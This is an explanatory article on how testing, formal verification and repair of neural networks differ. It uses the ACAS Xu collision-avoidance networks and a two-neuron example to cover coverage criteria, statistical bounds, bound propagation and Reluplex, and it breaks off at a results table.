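# Verification, testing and repair of neural networks: how they differ, and why analysis alone does not prevent errors

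## Networks, properties and errors

Testing, verification and repair are three ways of dealing with errors in a trained neural network. Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Verification means proving that the network meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers, or finding an input on which it does not. Repair means changing the network to meet a requirement it used to violate, while keeping the rest of its behaviour as close as possible to what it was. Testing and verification provide information about a network without changing it. Because repair changes the network, earlier test results and proofs may not hold for the repaired version.

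The difference between verification, testing and repair matters most where a wrong output can injure someone. Researchers have proposed neural networks for medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and aircraft control. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) points out that mistakes by neural networks have already led to deaths and wrongful arrests. How much each activity can do about such mistakes depends on what a network is, what it means for a network to meet a requirement, and what counts as an error.

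### The network as a function

A trained network is a function that takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the readings of a few sensors, and returns another list of numbers. It computes the output through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear step. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the ReLU (rectified linear unit) as a very common choice for this step. The ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(-3) = 0.

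The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, written θ. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts θ to bring the network's outputs on a collection of examples closer to the desired ones. After training, θ is fixed, and the function it determines, f_θ, always gives the same output for the same input x. The output for every possible input, including any wrong output, is therefore determined before the input arrives.

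Verification and repair both exploit the structure of ReLU networks. Each ReLU either copies its input or replaces it with zero. Across all the inputs for which the same neurons copy and the same neurons give zero, the network computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which amount to a linear function plus a constant. One or more neurons switch at the border of this set, where the slope can change but the output does not jump. The network is therefore linear in pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call linear regions, and its graph looks like a surface made of flat facets. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns of copying and zeroing, many of which no input produces.

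### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on these questions uses one set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them as scores in a table. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for the avionics of the time, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, while the 45 networks that can replace it take up under 3 megabytes.

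The system takes in seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, which the literature calls the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, relative to the heading of the system's own aircraft
- the intruder's heading, relative to the same line
- the speed of the system's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

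The time and the previous advisory only select which network to run. Nine time settings and five possible previous advisories give 45 networks, each of which takes the remaining five numbers as input. Each network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers usually choose the label with the highest.

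Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and 13,305 weights and biases. That is tiny by current standards, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 activation patterns, a 91-digit number.

### Properties and counterexamples

A requirement has to be exact before anyone can prove or refute it. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses a definition that covers most of the field. A property is a pair (X, Y), where X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of outputs allowed for them. The network satisfies the property when f_θ(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A specification is a collection of properties, and a network satisfies it when it satisfies all of them. A counterexample is an input x in X for which f_θ(x) falls outside Y, and one is enough to refute the property.

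The most familiar example is robustness to small changes in an image. For an image x with correct label c, the set X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most some small number ε. The set Y contains every list of scores in which no label scores higher than c. In one experiment, Boetius and colleagues used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with ε = 0.03, so X is a box in 784 dimensions around a single image. A full specification has one such property for each image its writer cares about, and it places no requirement on the network's output for images far from all of them.

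Katz and colleagues define robustness a little differently. They require only that the network give every input near x the same label it gives x, even if that label is wrong. A network can therefore be robust under this definition while mislabelling a picture and all those near it.

The safety rules for ACAS Xu have the same form. Rule φ2 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. The two angles may take any value. The allowed outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" does not have a higher score than all the other advisories. Low scores are good, so φ2 means that doing nothing must not be the worst-rated option when the intruder is far away and slow. The rule is quite weak, because doing nothing need not be the best-rated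 option. Other rules are stricter, such as one that requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

### Three things people call an error

The word "error" covers at least three situations, and much confusion about what testing or verification achieves comes from sliding between them.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong label. Sotoudeh and Thakur show a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. The standard for judging the label is what the photograph shows. Nobody has an exact description of the set of all squirrel photographs, so nobody can write "label every squirrel correctly" as a pair (X, Y). But people can write a property for this one photograph, or for a box or a line of images around it.

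When a network violates a property, the property itself may be poorly written. Katz and colleagues found that φ2 fails on 35 of the ACAS Xu networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is distant. On that judgement, the counterexamples to φ2 are genuine but harmless. Boetius and colleagues nonetheless chose φ2 for repair because more networks violate it than any other property in the set. That choice is reasonable for comparing repair methods, but repairing a violation of φ2 does not necessarily remove a danger.

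Finally, a network can behave harmfully in ways that no property in the specification describes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the networks and the aircraft together. Once a second a network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns accordingly, and the new positions become the next input. Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system, among them perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They tried to prove that no collision could occur, but their program found near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. It usually found them in less than a minute. In one case the unmanned aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system commands a turn that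 takes it back into the intruder's path.

Rules like φ2 constrain a single run of a single network. The collision results from many consecutive runs, the switching between networks and the way an aircraft turns, so a set of networks could satisfy every such rule and still produce it. Bak and Tran wrote down the missing requirement, but it applies to the networks and the aircraft together, and someone has to think of such a requirement before it can be checked.

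### A network with two neurons

The smallest useful example has one input, one output and two ReLUs:

f(x) = -a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x - 1)

Suppose training has set the parameters to a = b = 1. The numbers inside the ReLUs are also parameters, but this example keeps them fixed, so changing a or b alters the slopes of the pieces and does not move the borders between them.

For x between 0 and 1 the second ReLU gives zero, because x - 1 is not positive, and f(x) = -x. For x above 1 both ReLUs copy their inputs and f(x) = -x + (x - 1) = -1. The graph falls in a straight line from 0 to -1 and then runs flat. The specification has two properties:

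- P1: f(x) is at least -0.98 for all x in [0, 1].
- P2: f(x) is at most -0.98 for all x in [1.5, 2].

P2 holds, since f(x) = -1 on the whole of [1.5, 2]. P1 fails because the output on [0, 1] is -x, which is below -0.98 exactly when x is greater than 0.98. The counterexamples are the inputs in (0.98, 1], a fiftieth of the range that P1 covers, and their outputs miss the limit by at most 0.02. No requirement applies between 1 and 1.5, so no output there is a violation.

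The example simplifies one in Sotoudeh and Thakur. Their network has a third hidden neuron, active only for negative inputs, and has to meet different requirements. The two networks compute the same function for inputs from 0 to 2.

### Three questions about the same network

Boetius and colleagues write verification and repair in one notation, which also works for testing. Their satisfaction function s maps an output y to a number, with s(y) ≥ 0 exactly when y is allowed. For P1 we can use s(y) = y + 0.98, and for P2 s(y) = -0.98 - y. A positive value is then how far y is from a violation, and the absolute value of a negative one is the size of the violation.

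| Activity | Parameters θ | Inputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | fixed | a finite list x₁, …, x_N from X | is s(f_θ(x_i)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N? |
| Verification | fixed | all of X | minimise s(f_θ(x)) over x in X; is the minimum ≥ 0? |
| Repair | free | all of X | minimise J(θ) over θ, subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X |

A tester checks whether f fails at a finite set of inputs. However the tester chooses them, the result covers only those inputs. Boetius and colleagues describe each run as giving an upper bound on the worst value of s, since the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst seen so far. Running the two-neuron network at x = 0.5 gives s = 0.48 for P1, so the worst value over [0, 1] is 0.48 or lower, but this does not settle whether P1 holds.

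Verification also keeps the parameters fixed, but it looks for the worst value of s over all inputs in X. If that value is zero or more, the property holds everywhere in X. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample with the largest violation. For P1 the worst value is -0.02, at x = 1. For P2 it is 0.02, at every point of [1.5, 2]. With two neurons, the worst value can be read off the formula, but a network with hundreds of ReLUs requires a specialised program and sometimes hours of computing.

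In repair, the unknown is θ. The engineer searches for a parameter setting that is acceptable on every input in X and, among the acceptable settings, prefers the one with the smallest J. The function J measures how undesirable the change is, and can be the error on the training examples or the distance between the new and old parameters. Repair includes verification, because checking whether a candidate θ is acceptable means solving the verification problem for that θ. If the engineer requires acceptable outputs only on a finite list of inputs, the search has finitely many constraints, but its result covers only that list.

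Repairing P1 in the two-neuron network means finding values of a and b, preferably close to 1, such that -a·x + 0.98 ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1]. This condition does not cover P2, so an engineer who wants a guarantee that P2 still holds after the repair has to add it as a second constraint, -0.98 - f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in [1.5, 2].

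## Testing: what running chosen inputs can show

A test consists of an input and an oracle, the software engineering term for a way to judge the output. For the two-neuron network, the oracle is P1's satisfaction function s. A run at 0.5 passes, while a run at 0.99 gives s = -0.01 and fails. Neither run requires knowing the weights. Huang and colleagues point out that testing needs much less computation than verification and therefore works on state-of-the-art networks, but gives no proof.

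### Judging the output

A program cannot check a classifier's answers without an exact description of what counts as, say, a squirrel photograph. This is called the oracle problem, and few networks avoid it. Testers usually have people label every test input, but this is slow, and sometimes people cannot determine the correct label. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware, where even a security professional has trouble deciding whether a file is malicious without executing it. ACAS Xu is an easier case because a tester can compare a network's output with the original score table at any entry.

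Where no reference answer exists, testers can run several networks built for the same task on the same input and look for disagreements. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes this method, differential testing, as a "pseudo-oracle". If one driving network steers left and two others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the test does not show which. It also misses mistakes that all the networks share, which are a real concern when the networks learned from overlapping data.

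Testers can also use metamorphic testing, in which they take an input whose correct answer they know and change it in a way that should not affect the answer. Pei and colleagues show a road image on which Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving network correctly turns left, and a slightly darker copy on which it turns right and hits the guardrail. Nobody had to label the darker image, because darkening it does not change the correct direction to turn.

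The method works only if the change is harmless, and programs that generate test inputs often get this wrong. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors. The automated validators judged 84% of the generated inputs valid, meaning recognisable as members of the input domain, but valid inputs did not always keep their expected label. If a generator distorts a 4 until it looks like a 9 and the network answers 9, the test counts the generator's error as a failure of the network.

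A small limit ε on the change to each pixel makes such accidents unlikely, but it also excludes fog, rain and motion blur, which change many pixels greatly. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) omits the strict limit for this reason. Its tests cover more realistic conditions but depend more on the assumption that the original label is still correct for the changed image.

### Choosing the inputs

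The standard way to test a network is to use held-out data. Engineers set aside part of the labelled data before training and measure how often the trained network's answers on it are correct. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy on inputs of the same kind, but it is poor at finding rare errors, because the test data contains few of the situations that cause them. Pei and colleagues cite a Tesla on autopilot that hit a white trailer after failing to recognise it against a brightly lit sky, and a Google car that hit a bus after predicting that the bus would yield. According to them, neither company's test set included the situation that led to its crash.

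Fuzzing makes new inputs by altering existing ones. The fuzzer that Vekariya and colleagues describe starts with a queue of test images, called seeds, that the network classifies correctly. It picks a seed, changes the brightness or contrast or adds blur or weather effects, and runs the network on the result. A wrong label counts as a failure. The fuzzer can also be coverage-guided, meaning that it measures which parts of the network's internal behaviour a new image exercises and uses that measurement to guide further changes.

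Gradient search uses the weights. Training computes how the error changes with the parameters while holding the input fixed. An adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to an input that makes the network fail, holds the parameters fixed and computes how the error changes with the input. One widely used attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), looks for a change δ to an image x with label y that solves

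maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. PGD takes a step in the direction that raises L, moves the image back inside the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead puts the size of δ into the quantity it minimises, so that it looks for a small change that succeeds.

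The two-neuron network shows why searching downhill on the margin is so effective. On [0, 1] the margin for P1 is s = 0.98 - x, which falls as x grows. A search that starts at x = 0.5 and increases x by 0.1 at each step reaches x = 1 after five steps. There s = -0.02, which is the worst violation on the interval.

But if P1 also covered negative inputs, a gradient search that started at -0.5 would never move, because the network outputs 0 for all negative inputs and the slope there is zero. Gradient search is a falsifier, which means it can find a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The same is true of red-teaming language models, in which people or programs search for prompts that lead to harmful answers.

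### Coverage

Engineers decide when to stop testing ordinary software partly by measuring which statements of the program their tests have executed, since a statement that no test has reached could contain any bug. This measure is useless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, and what the network has learned is stored in the numbers it multiplies by. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input executed 100% of the code for most of the systems they examined.

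They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. For a set of neurons N, a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

NC = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons in N).

The single input that executed all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t, though. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same test images covered 96% of the neurons in one small digit classifier at a threshold of 0 and 4% at 0.75.

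Pei and colleagues' tool DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with differential testing and gradient search. It starts from an image that several networks label alike and changes the pixels to raise a combined score. The score rises when one network moves away from the shared label while the others keep it, and also when more neurons become active. Users can add constraints, such as keeping every pixel value between 0 and 255. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, DeepXplore found thousands of inputs that exposed errors, taking about a second for each on an ordinary laptop.

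It is unclear how much of this success is due to coverage. In the two-neuron network with t = 0, an input of 0.5 activates only the first neuron, and 1.5 activates both. Testing P1 at 0.5 and P2 at 1.5 therefore reaches 100% neuron coverage, but both tests pass and miss the fault in P1. Coverage also cannot distinguish a P1 test that finds the fault from one that misses it, since 0.99 fails and 0.5 passes, yet both activate exactly one neuron.

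Later criteria divide behaviour more finely. K-multisection coverage splits the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the training inputs of the two-neuron network ran from 0 to 2, 100 sections for the first neuron would each be 0.02 wide, and one of them would coincide with the faulty interval. With ten sections, a test at 0.9 would cover the section from 0.8 to 1 and miss the fault. In a large network, an error can also depend on a combination of neurons, and tests can cover every section of every neuron without producing that combination. Surprise coverage measures how far a test's internal activations lie from those of the training data, rather than counting neurons one at a time. It divides the range of distances into buckets and counts the buckets that the tests reach.

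### Does coverage help find faults?

Early studies suggested that increasing coverage helps find failures, because test sets with many failures also tended to have high coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures more likely came from the adversarial search the tools were running. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, from the same year, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

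Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage exposes more defects. They modified two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons of a layer, so that giving the term more weight would raise coverage. They then generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and counted an image as a detected defect if it fooled the network. Two attacks, eight networks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and defects. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of 64 results.

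The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% with no weight on the added term to 35% at the highest weight. Some of that fall may come from the set-up, since the added term competes with the part of the formula that drives the network towards a wrong answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they do not call it useless. Also in 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation with gradient methods in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises their results as showing that the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter was less effective than plain PGD.

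One response was Neural Coverage, a measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has no thresholds and uses the variances and covariances of neuron outputs. They reported that it outperformed the older criteria. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that it does not behave like coverage, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and -10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with values +5 and -5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

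Kim and colleagues also question what studies on both sides of the dispute have measured. A test suite of strange edge cases may find many faults while covering little of a network's ordinary behaviour, so coverage and fault-finding need not rise together. On this view, a weak correlation between them does not refute coverage as a measure of breadth, although it is still a good reason not to pursue coverage when the aim is to find faults. They add that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults and neglect ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong, which limits the evidence against coverage as much as the evidence for it. They also mention an encouraging result for Input Domain Coverage, a criterion that measures the variety of the inputs without reference to neurons and correlates strongly with fault detection.

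*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues, still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Vekariya and colleagues tested all 84 combinations of seven coverage criteria, three ways of picking seeds and four image collections. The criteria differed only modestly in the coverage they achieved, and retraining on the failures brought similar gains whichever criterion had guided the search. Running times differed widely, from about 128 minutes on average for the fastest criterion to more than 52 hours for the slowest, k-multisection coverage. Since every combination used some coverage criterion, the comparison does not show how much coverage guidance improves on changing images without it.

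The method of choosing seeds greatly affected how many of them led to a failure. Only 7% of the available seeds did so with the strategy of an older tool, TensorFuzz, compared with 65% with DeepHunter's strategy and 78% with a new one that spreads the effort more evenly. A fuzzer can therefore run for hours and report many failures while barely using most of its seeds.

### What a run of passes supports

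Random testing finds fewer faults per hour than a good search, but unlike a search, it lets us calculate how likely a network with a given failure rate is to pass every test. If the network fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, and the draws are independent, the probability that n tests all pass is (1 - p)^n.

P1 fails on 2% of its interval, so a test input drawn uniformly from that interval exposes the fault with probability p = 0.02. Fifty such tests all pass with probability 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. A 95% chance of finding the fault takes 149 tests, the smallest n for which 0.98^n ≤ 0.05, and a 99% chance takes 228.

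In practice nobody knows p, and the calculation has to run the other way. Suppose n tests have passed, and ask how large p could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible. Setting (1 - p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05 ≈ -3.

For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If n independent random tests all pass, they support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Fifty passes support a rate of at most 6%, and 3,000 passes a rate of at most one in a thousand. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such sets of n tests would have no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would require an assumption about how likely different rates were before testing.

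The bound applies only to a random sample. Ten thousand altered copies of one photograph are not ten thousand independent draws, and a clean result from a fuzzer or a gradient search gives no value of n to put into the formula. A search that finds 5,000 failures also does not show that failures are common, because it was designed to find them.

The sample also has to resemble the inputs that the network will receive in use. If the inputs to the two-neuron network are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, P1 fails on 20% of them, ten times the rate expected from uniform tests over [0, 1]. If the inputs never exceed 0.9, P1 never fails. An opponent who can choose the input will choose 1 every time, which makes the failure rate 100%.

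### Dijkstra's remark

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering in Rome that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", according to the published conference report. He repeated the point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a hardware multiplier with far too many pairs of inputs to try them all.

His argument applies well to neural networks. A 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 grey levels can take 256^784 forms, a number with 1,889 digits. If a property covers only a few thousand inputs, a tester can run them all, which amounts to verification. When there are too many inputs to run, showing that no counterexample exists requires a proof that covers all of them at once.

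The first half of the remark is, if anything, more true of a fixed network than of much ordinary software, because the network always gives the same output for a given input. If the oracle is right, a failed test shows that the network gets that input wrong, but not how many other inputs fail or why.

Statistical testing cannot show that a fault is absent, which was Dijkstra's objection to testing, but it can put an upper bound on how often the fault causes a failure. That is enough for many purposes. A photo-sorting program is good enough if it mislabels at most one picture in a thousand, and 3,000 tests on typical photographs without an error would support that error rate. Dijkstra's objection still applies in full when even very rare failures are unacceptable.

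### Failures too rare to test for

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours instead of tests. To support a rate of at most λ failures per hour at 95% confidence, the system has to run for about 3/λ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems prompted their work on the subject. Showing by testing that a system meets such a requirement takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 342 years. If the plan allows for a single failure, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

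In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One of the two possible solutions they examined was to use reliability growth models, which estimate the current failure rate from the history of failures and fixes. They found that these models still require excessive amounts of testing.

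The other possible solution is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 32,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only about one input in a billion. About 96,000 clean tests of each program would support the individual rates. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption, and they extend their negative conclusion to fault-tolerant software of this kind. To confirm that joint failures are that rare, a tester would again have to look for events that happen once in a billion runs. There is even less reason to assume independence for two networks trained on similar data.

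Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that the most demanding requirements are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that the most critical software usually lacks a rigorous demonstration of its dependability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

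Small networks run quickly enough to be tested billions of times. Three billion runs of one ACAS Xu network, which has 13,305 parameters, take roughly 40 trillion multiplications, well within reach of an ordinary computer. If the network passed every test, with the score table or a written property as the oracle, a tester could support a claim that it fails at most once in a billion runs. But the inputs would have to come from a model of how aircraft meet, and the claim would hold only for encounters drawn from that model. If the model leaves out a kind of encounter that makes up one in ten million real ones, and the network fails on all of these, it can pass all three billion tests and still fail a hundred times more often than claimed.

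## Verification: what a proof about a network covers

Three billion error-free runs of an ACAS Xu network support a claim about encounters drawn from one particular model of air traffic. If a verifier proves that the network satisfies a property (X, Y), the result does not depend on such a model and holds for every input in X, including inputs too rare to turn up in a random sample and inputs chosen by an adversary.

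### Three possible answers

A verifier returns "proven", "counterexample" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide. Much of the literature uses terms from logic and frames the problem as a search for a counterexample, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means that one exists and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proven" for a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, because stopping early makes them fast. A complete verifier also returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

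### Bounding the outputs

Bound propagation sends an interval through each neuron instead of a single number. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], multiplying by a negative number swaps the two ends, and a ReLU turns [a, b] into [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]. The final interval contains every output the network can produce on X, but it may be wider than the true range.

The two-neuron network f(x) = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) shows why the method is useful and where it is weak. Besides P1 and P2, let Q be the claim that f(x) is at least -1.2 for all x in [0.5, 1.5]. Q is true because f never goes below -1.

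| Claim | Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x - 1) | Interval for f(x) | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [-1, 0] | at least -0.98 |
| P2 | [1.5, 2] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [-1.5, -0.5] | at most -0.98 |
| Q | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [-1.5, 0] | at least -1.2 |

None of the three intervals gives a proof. For P1, the calculation reaches its lower bound of -1 at x = 1. Running the network at x = 1 also gives -1, so the verifier has found a counterexample. This run is necessary because a loose calculation could also produce a bound below -0.98.

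This happens with Q, where the bound of -1.5 combines the largest value of the first neuron, which requires x = 1.5, with the smallest value of the second, which requires x to be 1 or less. No single x gives both values, but interval arithmetic does not account for the neurons sharing an input, so the answer is "unknown". The answer for P2 is also "unknown", even though f is constant on [1.5, 2].

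### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. For Q, the natural split is at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. On [0.5, 1] that neuron outputs zero, so f(x) = -ReLU(x) and the lower bound is -1, which is enough for Q. On [1, 1.5] plain intervals still give a lower bound of -1.5. But both neurons now output their inputs unchanged, so the verifier can write the output as -x + (x - 1) = -1, which completes the proof of Q.

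A verifier that could not cancel terms would have to split the input range into smaller pieces. On a piece of [1, 1.5] with width w, plain intervals give a lower bound of -1 - w, so each piece must be at most 0.2 wide. Repeated halving produces four pieces of width 0.125, which are narrow enough. This takes very little computation with one input, but halving each of 784 pixel ranges would produce 2^784 boxes. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons instead.

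Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of two fixed numbers, the verifier can bound each neuron by straight lines. On [0.5, 1.5] the second neuron's output is never below α(x - 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since the first neuron copies its input there,

f(x) ≥ -x + α(x - 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1.5, where it equals -1.5 + 0.5α. A slope of 0 gives -1.5 again. A slope of 0.6 gives -1.2, which is enough to prove Q without any split. A slope of 1 gives the true minimum, -1.

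The strongest current verifiers combine these ideas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which improves its bounds by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. If the bounds still do not settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases, recomputes the bounds with the new constraints, and drops every case that the bounds now prove. If a tool can keep splitting until each neuron either copies its input or outputs zero throughout each case, the network is linear in each case and the tool can find the exact minimum. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but it can require up to 2^n cases for n ReLUs.

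### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues show in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Such networks can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, and no known algorithm solves all 3-SAT puzzles in time that grows only polynomially with their length.

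A network can encode a puzzle by having one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "A or not B or C", the sum t = A + (1 - B) + C counts the true terms. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 - t) gives 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if none is. Adding the outputs of these neurons over all clauses gives the number of broken clauses.

An input such as 0.5 is neither true nor false and must be ruled out, so the network also adds up ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier asked to prove that at least one total is always positive will therefore either prove that the puzzle has no solution or return a counterexample that solves it. If a verifier were fast on every ReLU network, it could solve every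 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The construction needs c + 2v ReLUs for c clauses and v variables. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this size built from random puzzles whose answers the designer already knew.

NP-completeness describes worst-case difficulty. Trained networks are often far easier to verify than their number of neurons suggests, because many ReLUs are either always active or always inactive over a small region X, and the verifier doesn't need to split these into two cases.

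### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, according to *Reluplex*. The Reluplex program extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from values that may break some of the constraints and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the value the ReLU would produce for that input.

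P1 shows how this works. The program searches for an x in [0, 1] with an output of -0.99 or less, starting with x = 0 and an output of 0. The output is too high, so the program raises the first neuron's output to 0.99, which lowers f to -0.99. That neuron's input is still 0, and a ReLU can't output 0.99 from an input of 0, so the program raises x to 0.99. The second neuron then has an input of -0.01 and an output of 0, which is correct for a ReLU. Every constraint now holds, so the program has found a counterexample, x = 0.99, without having to consider separate cases for a neuron being on or off.

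For a true claim such as Q, these corrections never succeed, so Reluplex has to split on a neuron and refute both cases. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could ignore many ReLUs, which reduced the search by an order of magnitude or more.

Katz et al. applied Reluplex to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They proved, among other properties, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advisory.

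Besides the many violations of φ2, Reluplex found that network N2,9 violates property 8. This network is used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time. Property 8 covers encounters in which the intruder is behind and flying in nearly the same direction. The network should then advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but Reluplex found an input on which it does neither. This is more serious than a violation of φ2, because the system would issue an advisory that its designers had ruled out. One such input refutes the property but does not show how many other encounters lead to the same mistake.

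The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers asked tools to check four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, which made 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools decided all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

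Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the questions (94%) correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions concerned tiny networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the rest.

The share varies greatly between benchmarks, as a selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows.

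| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proven | Counterexamples | Not solved |
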